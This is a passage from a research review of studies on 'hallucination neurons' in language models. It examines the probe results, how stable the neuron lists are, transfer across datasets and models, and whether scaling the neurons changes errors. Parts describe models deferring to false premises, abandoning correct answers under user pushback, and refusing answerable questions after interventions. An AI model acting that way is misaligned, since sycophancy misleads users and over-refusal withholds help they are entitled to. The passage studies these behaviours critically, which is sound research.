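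Cavus and colleagues successfully replicated the original detection result at about the same strength, in a model the original study had already covered. With the probe trained on TriviaQA, their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) was 71% on TriviaQA, 65% on NQ-Open and 78% on BioASQ, against 77%, 71% and 71% in the original. They write that their results exceed the original ones, but their comparison doesn't work because it uses two different measures. Their own margins are AUROC minus 0.5, while the original margins they quote are differences in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons. They also attribute the original margins to a different model family, although the figures exactly match the Gemma-3-4B results of Gao and colleagues.

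Their findings about correlated neurons and shifting lists come from five checks, which they propose as a minimum standard for claims that particular neurons are special. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B by question set.

| Check | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one | Above about 30% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
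| Average Jaccard similarity of lists from resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of the list that also ranks at the top under an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Effect of scaling the neurons, compared with random neurons from the same layers | No difference | Small effect | Not reported | Not reported |
| Jaccard similarity with the TriviaQA list | Near 0 | – | 0.29 | 0.08 |

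The thresholds are rules of thumb, as Cavus and colleagues acknowledge, and some are hard for short lists to meet. Two lists of four neurons that share three have a Jaccard similarity of 3/5, or 0.6, so at that length only identical lists pass. Cavus and colleagues also don't report how many randomly chosen neurons have a close partner, which the correlation check needs as a baseline. If most do, a high share among H-neurons would reflect the model in general more than anything specific to H-neurons.

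Even so, an independent result supports the same conclusion. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each classifier with five random seeds, the resulting neuron lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467. Two lists of 50 neurons with that similarity share about 32. Vaddi and Vaddi call this moderate agreement and take it as confirmation of a real signal. They are right, because chance would give almost no overlap, but about a third of each list depends on the seed.

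### Why the search picks one neuron over its near-twin

An L1 penalty can drop one of two neurons even if they aren't identical. Suppose the scores of neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.9. In one training sample, A's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with errors and B's have 0.48. The arithmetic is simplest for a classifier that minimizes squared error on standardized scores, but logistic regression behaves similarly.

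With a penalty of strength λ, A enters first and gets a weight of 0.50 − λ. B can enter only if the part of the errors that A leaves unexplained is worth more than the penalty:

0.48 − 0.9 × (0.50 − λ) > λ

This holds only when λ is below 0.3. When λ is between 0.3 and 0.5, the list includes A but not B, even though B is almost as good a predictor. If the two neurons were uncorrelated, B would enter the list as soon as λ fell below 0.48.

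If the two correlations with errors were swapped in another sample, the same penalty would select B and leave out A. With a few hundred training examples, chance can easily reverse a difference of 0.02. An L2 penalty of strength 0.3 would keep both neurons in either sample, with weights of about 0.25 and 0.20.

Either neuron works for detection, so accuracy can stay stable even when the list of selected neurons changes. The list is misleading only if someone takes it to show where hallucinations originate.

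### From trivia to medicine

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether a detector still works on a new subject. Cavus and colleagues applied Gemma's TriviaQA probe to BioASQ without retraining, and it scored 0.868, higher than on TriviaQA itself. But Vaddi and Vaddi's trivia classifiers averaged between 0.510 and 0.634 in other domains.

However, the studies tested different kinds of transfer. All three question sets in the Gemma study ask for a short fact, and none of the sets used by Vaddi and Vaddi is biomedical. The studies also labelled answers differently. Cavus and colleagues dropped every question with mixed results, which removes the hard cases. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, so part of a probe's score could have come from detecting refusals. Vaddi and Vaddi labelled each question by matching the model's answer against the reference, without filtering out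 mixed results.

BioASQ also seems to have been an easy target in the Gemma study, because each of the three probes scored highest on it, whichever dataset the probe was trained on. The BioASQ probe transferred much less well to the other datasets, scoring 0.969 on BioASQ but 0.626 on TriviaQA and 0.646 on NQ-Open, so it probably relied on something particular to BioASQ. The neuron lists selected on BioASQ and NQ-Open did not overlap, yet the NQ-Open probe scored 0.809 on BioASQ. Two lists can therefore carry much the same information without sharing a neuron, which weakens any inference from different neurons to different mechanisms, or vice versa.

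Vankadaru and colleagues used only medical questions, which helps separate the effect of format from that of subject. They had two sets of exam questions and two versions of PubMedQA, which asks yes-or-no questions about research papers. They trained a detector on each set and tested it on all four. Across their four models, the published scores average about 0.77 on the detector's own set, 0.67 on the other set of the same type, and 0.55 on sets of the other type. The last figure is close to Vaddi and Vaddi's cross-domain average, so in this study at least, a change of task was enough to make a detector fail even when the subject stayed the same.

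Vankadaru and colleagues' main detection scores need more caution because they pool the four sets, which differ greatly in difficulty. The pooled AUROCs were 0.77 to 0.86. PMC-LLaMA got about 74% of the exam questions wrong but only 7% of the artificial PubMedQA questions. Based on the published counts, a detector that used only which set each question came from would score about 0.76 for this model, against 0.767 for the neuron probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 0.67, well below the probe's 0.863, so that probe clearly detects more than differences between the sets.

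This also affects the finding that, in each model's best layer, 500 randomly chosen neurons scored within 0.007 of the best selected set. Selection helped mainly when the set had fewer than about 50 neurons. These results suggest that the signal is spread widely over the layer, but part of what the 500 neurons detect is probably the type of question, which many neurons are likely to respond to.

Format can't be the whole explanation either. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the final hidden states of Qwen, Phi and Llama models. Probes for TriviaQA, NQ and a third factual set, SimpleQA, worked on one another's questions, but transfer to and from BioASQ was poor. With an L1 penalty, the probes for most pairs of tasks shared under 15% of the hidden-state dimensions they used, compared with over 30% for TriviaQA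 and NQ. These findings conflict with the Gemma result and with the original study's success on BioASQ. The difference in methods may explain the conflict, since Azizian and colleagues read the whole hidden state at the end of the answer, while the H-neuron studies read individual neurons on the answer's own words. Nobody has yet tested this by running both methods on the same answers.

### Cues in the answers

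Some probes may fail to transfer because they learn a shortcut in training. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, a probe can score well by measuring length, then fail on a dataset where length is unrelated to correctness. To block this shortcut, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to judge whether the added word was appropriate. Right and wrong answers appear equally often with each word, so the probe can't infer the label from length or style alone.

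They trained on TriviaQA and tested on two other sets, HaluEval and PopQA. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma-2-2B.

| Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary right/wrong | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| With the added word | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |

The new labels barely lowered scores in the setting where the probes were trained, and they helped a lot in other settings. Across three small models, they gave the better score in five of six transfers. The two kinds of probe also read the model at different tokens, which may account for some of the improvement. The probes were small neural networks trained on the residual stream, and the same labels have not been tested with a sparse list of neurons.

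Benchmarks can contain even cruder cues. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that four of six common test sets put both the right answer and a hallucinated one in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the two texts reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a model. Bhandari and colleagues used only HaluEval's questions. On HaluBench, a mixed set without this flaw, probes trained on labelled examples averaged 0.879 across twelve models from six families, ranging from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had its own probes, which used whole hidden states, so the result extends the evidence for method transfer in detection generally to more families and larger models, but it doesn't support detection from short lists of neurons.

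The exception was RAGTruth, where the model answers from supplied documents and experts mark claims that the documents don't support. All 22 detection methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Training on more varied data may not solve the problem. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two sets of questions at a time and tested them on a third. Neither its own method nor an ordinary linear probe transferred robustly.

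### Five kinds of error in one citation

Chen and colleagues found that probes transferred poorly even between parts of a single reference. They asked models for references on 50 computer science topics and checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) against a database and web searches. For each field, they trained a probe on Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states, using only that field's tokens. The probes were dense, so they did not pick out a small set of neurons.

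Each probe detected errors in its own field well, with an AUROC between 0.812 and 0.922, but scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on the other four fields. A probe that detects invented author lists is therefore nearly useless for detecting an invented title in the same reference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents each kind of error separately.

But part of this may be because the probe for years learned that some years are wrong more often than others, a cue that couldn't help with author names. That probe worked best at layer 2 of 64, where it scored 0.830, and got worse with depth. That early in the network, the hidden state probably contains little more than the token itself and its neighbours. A classifier trained only on the text of each field would show how much of the detection comes from such patterns.

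In an appendix, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B. Detection within each field was again strong, but transfer between fields was noticeably higher than in Qwen. They conclude that models differ in how far they separate the fields. A developer who needed five separate detectors for Qwen might therefore need fewer for Mistral, and would have to test each new model.

When Chen and colleagues moved from hidden states to neurons in Qwen, they searched each field separately. The lists ranged from 30 neurons for DOIs to 224 for titles. Two thirds of the DOI neurons were in the first third of the network, while 60% of the author neurons were in the middle third. These results don't fit well with the idea of a single set of hallucination neurons, even within one model and one narrow task.

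### What would count as the counterpart?

To check whether an H-neuron in one model has a counterpart in another, researchers need to know which neuron to match, which is hard when the lists of H-neurons are unstable. If neurons A and B behave almost identically, a search in one model may return A while a search in another returns B's counterpart. Comparing the two lists would then show no match, even though both models contain both neurons.

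In an extreme case, a model might have ten groups of five interchangeable neurons, and the search might pick one neuron at random from each group. If we ran the search on the model and on an exact copy, with different training questions, the two lists of neurons would agree in two groups out of ten on average. That gives a Jaccard similarity of about 2/18, or 0.11, which would make two identical models look almost unrelated.

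Real lists are more stable than that, but the same limit applies. If repeated searches in Gemma agree at only 0.47, a similarity of 0.4 between Gemma and another model, after matching their neurons, would be close to the highest we could expect. The same 0.4 would be a weak result if repeated searches agreed at 0.95. A comparison between models is therefore hard to interpret without the repeat-search figure for each.

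Which neurons are selected also depends on the token position. Vankadaru and colleagues selected the top 50 neurons at two token positions around the start of the answer, and the two lists barely overlapped (Jaccard similarity of 0.004 to 0.032). The activity patterns of the top 500 neurons at each position were much more alike, scoring 0.86 to 0.95 on a standard measure of representational similarity. They take this to mean that the signal persists while the neurons carrying it change. However, they don't report the score for 500 random neurons, which might be as high.

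Chen and colleagues kept only the neurons that many repeated searches selected. This makes the list more stable, but it can also discard good neurons. If two neurons are nearly interchangeable and each is selected in half of the searches, neither passes a 60% threshold and both are dropped. Chen and colleagues added an L2 penalty, which reduces this risk.

It would be better to match whole groups of correlated neurons. Researchers would look for each group's counterparts among all the neurons of the second model, including those that model's own search left out, and then test whether the counterparts predict its errors. This avoids mistaking an arbitrary choice between correlated neurons for a difference between models. But it also makes the fix less targeted, because a group may contain many more neurons than the short list, and some of them may have other functions.

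## What happens when the neurons are turned down

A detector works about equally well with either of two near-identical neurons, but a fix that switches off only one may fail because the other stays active. Several groups have changed the selected neurons while a model answers questions. Their results provide little evidence that this reduces wrong answers, partly because some of the experiments measured something else.

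### What switching off a neuron can change

A model chooses its next token by comparing scores, and each neuron's output vector raises some scores and lowers others. Leaving aside later layers and the final rescaling of the residual stream, switching off neuron *j* changes the score of token *t* by

−*aⱼ* (*wₜ* · *dⱼ*)

where *aⱼ* is the neuron's activation, *dⱼ* is its output vector, and *wₜ* is the vector the model uses to score token *t*. Suppose a neuron adds 1 point to a wrong answer and nothing to the alternatives. Here are three questions on which the model would normally give that wrong answer:

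| | Usual wrong answer | Correct answer | Refusal | Another wrong answer | Model now gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 10 → 9 | 9.5 | 8 | 7 | The correct answer |
| Question 2 | 10 → 9 | 4 | 9.5 | 7 | A refusal |
| Question 3 | 10 → 9 | 4 | 8 | 9.5 | A different wrong answer |

The correct answer wins only on the first question, where it was already a close second. On the other two, the model has at most a weak trace of the fact, and removing the neuron promotes whichever answer ranked next. Suppression can't supply a missing fact because it only removes part of what the network has computed. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, also separates these cases. A model that lacks a fact needs outside evidence, such as a search result, while a model that ignored a passage in its prompt may only need to use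 that passage better.

The search for H-neurons uses questions that a model got wrong ten times out of ten. On those questions, the model probably scores the correct answer far below the wrong one. Suppression would have a better chance of raising accuracy on questions that the model sometimes gets right.

A few dozen fixed output vectors also can't directly favour "Canberra" on one question and "1912" on the next. They could make the model more or less likely to answer, and later layers might then retrieve facts the model has stored. So we should expect a general-purpose fix to change how often a model answers more than how much it gets right.

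### Compliance in six models

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in all six of their models. Their theory is that models hallucinate because they are too eager to satisfy the user, so they measured "over-compliance" instead of counting wrong answers to ordinary questions. A model fails one test if it accepts a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, and another if it answers from an invented passage in the prompt. It fails a third if it first answers correctly but switches to a wrong answer when the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They found that amplifying the neurons generally made models more willing to go along with harmful requests.

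Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor, but not always smoothly. Gemma-3-4B gave in to pushback more often at first, then less often, as the factor increased. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points of compliance per unit of the factor, switching the neurons off would lower compliance by only about 2 to 3 points on average.

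The scaling factors also run from 0 to 3, where 1 leaves a neuron unchanged, so the range extends twice as far into amplification as into suppression. Results over the whole range therefore depend more on amplification, whereas a fix would use only suppression. Gao and colleagues describe no control that scales random neurons, so some of the change could come from disturbing the model, whichever neurons are scaled. Random disturbance is a less natural explanation for a rise in compliance across several tests and models, but only a control could measure how much it contributes.

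Lower compliance isn't always an improvement. The test with invented passages comes from a benchmark that counts following the passage as correct, but Gao and colleagues treat it as a failure. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is right if the user asks what the document says and wrong if the user asks who holds the office today. The pushback test counts only changes from right to wrong, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, even though it would also keep its wrong answers.

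The false-premise test is closer to hallucination, but it measures both whether a model has the correct fact and whether it corrects the user. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises and found that routine task requests suppress factual correction. A model can have the correct fact and still carry on with the task, and in such cases turning a neuron down could help because the fact isn't missing.

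The original scaling experiments measured over-compliance, but some later papers describe the results as if they were about accuracy. Chen and colleagues write that suppressing H-neurons reduced errors in factual question answering. Vaddi and Vaddi first describe the scaling as controlling hallucination rates, then note that the original outcome was over-compliance. The original experiments did not test whether suppression also reduces ordinary errors, leaving that to the repeat studies.

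### Wrong answers to ordinary questions

Vaddi and Vaddi tested this in Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Gao's group had also used the last two. They scaled the neurons for each subject by 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 or 3 while each model answered 200 new questions per subject. When the neurons were switched off, the hallucination rate rose by 0.0019 (*p* = 0.316), or about seven extra wrong answers in 3,600 questions. When they were scaled by 3, the rate fell by 0.0006. Scaling random neurons had almost no effect.

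Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that H-neurons are markers of hallucination but not an effective way to control it. This is the most direct evidence against the fix, but the test had weaknesses. In five of the six subjects, the model picks an option or classifies a text, so a neuron that affects the willingness to answer would have little effect. An effect confined to trivia, the remaining subject, would be only a sixth as large in the average, although they report that all effects stayed below one percentage point.

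They also count neurons with negative weights, which signal correct answers, as H-neurons. If they switched off both kinds together, the effects could have cancelled out.

Cavus and colleagues found an effect, but in the wrong direction. They measured the share of correct answers on 500 questions per condition, with five random seeds:

| | Neurons off | Normal | Neurons doubled | Random-neuron baseline |
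|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA (9 neurons) | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B on BioASQ (7 neurons) | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Both drops under suppression were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001 and *p* = 0.026). Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation that the neurons have causal control, but it confirms only that they have some influence. If suppressing hallucination neurons improved factual answers, accuracy should have risen. Doubling the neurons' activation also lowered accuracy, so accuracy does not consistently rise or fall as activation increases.

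The comparison with random neurons is also less favourable than Cavus and colleagues' summary suggests. In Gemma, suppressing random neurons caused a drop of 1.4 points, more than half the drop from suppressing the H-neurons. In MedGemma, it caused a rise of 1.8 points, twice as large as the change from suppressing the H-neurons. The significance tests compare suppression with the normal model, not with random neurons, so they can't show that suppressing the selected neurons has a different effect from suppressing random ones. Cavus and colleagues, like Vaddi and Vaddi, also count every neuron with a non-zero weight as an H-neuron, so their list may include some that support correct answers.

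The automatic judge also marks every explicit refusal as incorrect, so the published figures show the loss of correct answers but not what happened to the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 trivia questions, Gemma normally gives about 496 correct answers, and 472 with the neurons off. The other 528 responses could all be wrong answers, or 100 of them could be refusals. In the second case, wrong answers would have fallen from at most 504 to 428, a real reduction in hallucination, but with 24 fewer correct answers.

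### Better titles and worse venues

Chen and colleagues got the most encouraging result by switching off a separate set of neurons for each part of a citation in Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the share of citations in which each part was correct.

| Part | Neurons switched off | Normal | Own neurons off | Change | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 82.8% | +6.5 | 59.9% |
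| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 23.7% | +6.2 | 15.3% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 46.5% | −2.0 | 40.8% |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 35.1% | −6.1 | 35.2% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 55.2% | +0.6 | 49.1% |

The average change is about one point. For titles and authors, accuracy fell almost steadily as the scaling factor rose from 0 to 4, which we would expect if those neurons promoted errors. For the author neurons, accuracy was about 24% at factors of 0 and 0.5, 17.5% at the normal factor of 1, 13.3% at 2 and 8.5% at 4.

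The sample was small, with ten topics, two citation styles and five references per prompt in each condition. The percentages are consistent with 74 correct titles out of 97 normally and 82 out of 99 with the title neurons off. For author lists, they are consistent with 17 correct out of 97 normally and 23 out of 97 with the author neurons off. If the references were independent, chance would produce differences this large about a quarter of the time. Another result also suggests chance: quadrupling the DOI neurons, which should have caused more errors, raised author accuracy to 23.7%, the same as switching off the author neurons did.

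Chen and colleagues rely mainly on the comparison with random neurons, which the selected neurons beat on four parts and tied on one. Their test gives *p* = 0.062, the lowest value possible with four usable pairs (1/16, or 0.0625), so it could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. The control is also puzzling because it did unusual damage, which makes any other intervention look good by comparison. Switching off at most a few hundred random neurons out of 1.77 million cut title accuracy by 16 points, while similar controls in Vaddi and Vaddi's three models changed almost nothing.

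Quadrupling the title neurons reduced accuracy to 4.7% on titles and to between 0% and 10.6% on every other part. That looks more like a general breakdown than a targeted increase in invented titles. The random control covered only suppression, so it doesn't show whether quadrupling other neurons would have the same effect.

The task doesn't fix which papers the model must cite, so its score can improve if it lists better-known ones. Even a real improvement therefore wouldn't show that the model recalled a fact it had been missing. Listing better-known papers would still help someone who needs a bibliography, but it wouldn't help with a question that has only one right answer.

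### The same recipe in several models

Steering can test a larger change than turning down a few neurons. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried the same steering method on seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the average difference in hidden states between hallucinated and correct answers to TriviaQA questions. They then added this vector to the residual stream or subtracted it, at three strengths in each direction, in a single layer and at a single position just before the answer began.

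No wrong answer became correct in any model or at any strength. The published accuracies imply about 2,400 wrong answers, so a recipe with even a small benefit should have corrected a few. But an exact zero is suspicious, because Roy and colleagues got the same result when they let the model choose its words with some randomness, and asking again in that setting should occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one. They don't report how often steering changed an answer at all. The result counts against this recipe, but it is weak evidence about steering over several layers or throughout an answer.

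Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, used a gentler method on OPT-125M, Phi-3-mini and LLaMA 3-8B. They call their targets neurons, but these are 50 individual numbers in the residual stream, which many neurons write to. At each step a probe estimates the probability *c* that the model is hallucinating. If *c* is above 0.45, the method reduces each target number *h* that exceeds its usual ceiling *b*:

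new *h* = *h* − 0.9 × *c* × (*h* − *b*)

The ceiling is the 80th percentile of the values seen with truthful answers. If the ceiling is 2, the current value is 3 and the probability is 0.8, the value drops by 0.72 to 2.28.

The "downstream accuracy" that the abstract reports as improved in all three models is the accuracy of classifying held-out examples as true or false from the model's activations. With about 150 held-out examples, the improvement is three more correct classifications in OPT and one each in Phi and LLaMA. When the models had to rank the right answer first on 100 multiple-choice questions, LLaMA's score rose from 29 to 33, while the other two models each lost a point, going from 24 to 23 and from 29 to 28. None of the models' free answers exactly matched the reference, before or after the change. LLaMA's gain of four was half of what Yocam and colleagues got from DoLA, a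 method that compares the predictions of early and late layers and selects no neurons.

### Trading hallucinations for refusals

Interventions change refusals more reliably. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models from five families on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. They measured the difference in score between the best token that starts an answer and the best token that starts a refusal, then learned which attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks affect it. They selected 2% to 12% of each model's heads and blocks. A single block contains thousands of neurons, so changing these parts is a much larger intervention than scaling H-neurons.

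Amplifying the parts that promote refusal by a factor of up to 3 reduced unsupported answers in all ten models, but it also made the models refuse questions they could have answered. Amplifying the parts that promote answering had the opposite effects. The table gives averages over the models and data sets.

| | Answers per 100 unanswerable questions | Refusals per 100 answerable questions | Total errors |
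|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 29.6 | 32.0 | 61.6 |
| Refusal parts amplified | 19.7 | 41.5 | 61.2 |
| Answering parts amplified | 41.8 | 21.0 | 62.8 |

Scaling made the models more or less cautious but no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so the combined rate of refusing the former and answering the latter hardly changed. Nguyen and colleagues got a much better result when they left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on the contributions of the same parts. Refusals fell to 12.7 per 100 answerable questions. The classifier's average accuracy of 81.4% implies about 24.5 answers per 100 unanswerable questions, for a total of about 37. This total covers only errors in deciding whether to answer, since the study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions.

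Removing the parts that promote answering, the closest match to suppressing H-neurons, backfired. When Nguyen and colleagues did this, 31.7% of decisions flipped from refusing to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way. These parts promote answering more strongly when the question is answerable, so they help the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Removing them lowered the AUROC of the answer-or-refuse score by 0.17, compared with 0.069 for random parts. Suppressing a unit that promotes answers may therefore make the model worse at refusing at the right time.

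*Dr. No* (2026) applies a related idea to models that read images by steering SAE features linked to answering or abstaining. It also treats the problem as a trade-off between refusing unsupported questions and keeping correct answers.

Developers can also make a model refuse more often by adding an instruction to the prompt, without changing any neurons. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (2026) tested instructions to refuse on 50 items with three older OpenAI models. The instructions alone reduced hallucination sharply, but two of the models then refused 10% of the answerable items. The test is small, but it sets a useful standard. A neuron-level fix that mainly makes a model more cautious should offer a better trade-off between hallucinations and unnecessary refusals than a prompt instruction, which works on any model that follows instructions.

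### Why a good detector can be a poor lever

A neuron that responds to obscure names may predict many wrong answers, but switching it off would not make the names any more familiar.

Redundancy could also hide a real causal effect. Suppose five near-identical neurons each add one unit to a harmful signal, and the search selects one of them. That neuron predicts errors as well as all five would, but switching it off removes only a fifth of the signal. Most of the neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma had closely similar neurons outside the list, so redundancy could explain some of the weak results. Cavus and colleagues propose a stronger control that draws from these similar neurons. Switching off whole groups of similar neurons would test the explanation directly.

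Because CETT ignores sign, the search may also pick a neuron that adds its output vector before some errors and subtracts it before others. Switching that neuron off could then have opposite effects that cancel out on average.

If the neurons are useful only as detectors, they have to compete with simpler ones. The obvious rival is the model's confidence, based on the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its own answer. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the usual length-adjusted score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. Roy and colleagues compared this kind of score with probes of hidden states on TriviaQA:

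| Model | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence scored higher in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, by 0.101 and 0.081 in the two largest. (The paper's introduction gives gaps of 0.157 and 0.087 for these two, which don't match its detailed results.) A confidence score needs no labelled examples or search for neurons, so developers can use the same formula on any model whose token probabilities they can see. However, the model has to start answering before confidence can be measured, while a probe can flag a question beforehand.

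These probes read whole hidden states at the start of the answer, so they were not H-neuron detectors. The H-neuron probe that Cavus and colleagues trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.811 in Gemma, higher than any confidence score in the table, but they had removed the questions with mixed results. Gao and colleagues compared H-neurons only with random neurons. H-neurons would justify the extra work only if they outperformed confidence scores on the same answers or improved detection when combined with those scores.

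### Which effects replicate

The interventions differ so much that their effect sizes can't be averaged. The table compares what each group changed and measured.

| Study | Models | What they changed | Outcome | Random control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6 | About 9 to 240 neurons | Compliance | None described | Generally lower when suppressed |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | 3 | Under 0.1% of neurons | Wrong answers | Yes | No clear change |
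| Cavus and colleagues | 2 | 7 or 9 neurons | Correct answers | Yes | Slightly fewer when suppressed |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | 30 to 224 neurons | Correct citation parts | For suppression only | Two parts better, two worse, one about the same |
| Roy and colleagues | 7 | One steering vector | Wrong answers corrected | None described | None corrected |
| Yocam and colleagues | 3 | 50 residual-stream numbers | Multiple-choice score | None described | Higher in one model, slightly lower in two |
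| Nguyen and colleagues | 10 | 2% to 12% of heads and blocks | Answering or refusing | For removal | More refusals when refusal parts amplified |

The increase in correct answers has not replicated. The gains for titles and authors come from one model and a small sample, and the two Gemma models gave fewer correct answers. The drop in wrong answers has not replicated either, although the only study to count wrong answers across several subjects used mostly classification tasks. The effect with the broadest support is a change in how readily a model goes along with a prompt or attempts an answer. But the evidence for small sets of neurons comes from one research group that did not use a random control, and the evidence on refusals comes from much larger parts of the network.

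The method transfers only in a limited way. The same procedure can shift behaviour in several model families, but nobody has shown that it reduces hallucinations in several families without losing correct answers. Gao and colleagues write that simple suppression or amplification "proves insufficient for effective control" and call for more sophisticated interventions that preserve a model's usefulness.

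### Side effects on other abilities

Most of these studies report little about what else the intervention changed. Yocam and colleagues checked the most broadly, measuring perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, and accuracy on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Perplexity was unchanged to two decimal places in all three models. MMLU accuracy rose from 20% to 21% in OPT and stayed at 40% in Phi and 42% in LLaMA.

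The method does nothing unless the probe suspects a hallucination, and perfectly unchanged perplexity suggests that it seldom or never acted on the sentences used to measure it. This selectivity is a real advantage over permanently changing the neurons, which affects every token. But the result doesn't show how much damage the method does when it acts, although the paper describes it as proof of a surgical intervention. MMLU is also a poor test for OPT, which already scored below the 25% that guessing would give.

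Chen and colleagues checked only that the model still produced citations in the required format. It did so 100% of the time under suppression, 99% under amplification and 97% with random neurons off. But switching off the author neurons lowered title accuracy from 76.3% to 69.1%, so a repair to one part of a citation may damage another. The format also requires every field, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether suppression would make the model more likely to report an author as unknown.

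Cavus and colleagues didn't test general ability, and they call such a test the most important next step for anyone who wants to use H-neurons in an intervention. Without that test, the drop in accuracy they measured could mean either that the neurons help with factual recall or that switching them off makes the model slightly worse at everything.

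## Whether the same neurons recur in other models

If one list of neurons worked in many models, most developers could skip searching for their own. Such a list is easy to share among a base model and its fine-tuned versions, because fine-tuning doesn't change how the neurons are numbered. In separately trained models, the same number doesn't identify corresponding neurons, so someone must first find each neuron's counterpart, which may not exist.

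### From tuned models back to base models

Gao and colleagues tested the easiest case by applying the classifier they had trained on each instruction-tuned model, unchanged, to the base version, which had learned only to continue text. To get short answers from the base models, they added "Answer:" after each question and kept only the first line of each reply.

The classifiers beat guessing by a wide margin in all six base models, on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ. On TriviaQA, their AUROC was above 0.86 for both Mistral models. This is the best evidence that a list of H-neurons can work in a second model without a new search. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons form during the original training, not during tuning.

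However, they compared the classifiers only with guessing. In the tuned models, random neurons also carried some information about errors, and a classifier built on random neurons might have worked in the base models too. The test shows that a signal of errors survives tuning, but not that H-neurons preserve it better than other neurons.

The result also bears on what the neurons do. Gao and colleagues think H-neurons express an excessive willingness to satisfy the user, but a base model has had no training in satisfying users. They answer that training to predict the next word already rewards a fluent guess over an admission of ignorance. However, a neuron that responds to obscure names would produce the same AUROCs, since the names are equally obscure to both versions of the model.

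A second test looked at how much tuning had altered each neuron's weights. For the up vector and the output vector, Gao and colleagues calculated

drift = 1 − cos(vector before tuning, vector after tuning)

which is 0 if the vector still points the same way. They put the two drifts on a common scale, averaged them, and ranked all the neurons in a model from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed). A random set of neurons would have an average rank of 0.5. The H-neurons of Mistral-Small-24B averaged about 0.97, so tuning had hardly touched them. In the Gemma and Llama models the averages were above 0.58, which can be a much weaker tendency. An average of exactly 0.58 would mean that the typical H-neuron had changed less than 58% of all neurons.

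An average of 0.58 is stronger evidence when the list of neurons is longer. Chance alone typically moves the average by 0.1 in either direction for a list of about nine neurons, as in Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 0.02 for a list of about 240, as in Gemma-3-27B. Gao and colleagues report *p* < 0.001 for the Gemma and Llama models, so the shorter lists presumably averaged well above 0.58.

The measure also leaves out the gate vector, which helps determine when a neuron is active. If tuning changed a neuron's gate vector but not its up and output vectors, the neuron could activate on different text and the measured drift would still be zero. Even a neuron with all three vectors unchanged can behave differently if tuning has changed the earlier layers that feed it.

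Gao and colleagues did not scale the neurons in the base models, so this evidence covers only detection. They also tested transfer from tuned models to base models, whereas most developers would want to transfer from base to tuned, or from one tuned model to another.

### Three neurons in Gemma and MedGemma

Cavus and colleagues compared the general-purpose Gemma 3 4B with its medical relative, MedGemma 4B. In separate searches, they found nine neurons in Gemma using TriviaQA and seven in MedGemma using BioASQ. The two sets shared three neurons, a Jaccard similarity of 3/13, or 0.23. Two of those three also turned up in searches of Gemma with other questions.

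| Neuron | Gemma lists that include it | MedGemma list that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, neuron 4146 | TriviaQA, BioASQ | BioASQ |
| Layer 26, neuron 3593 | TriviaQA, NQ-Open | BioASQ |
| Layer 29, neuron 5754 | TriviaQA | BioASQ |

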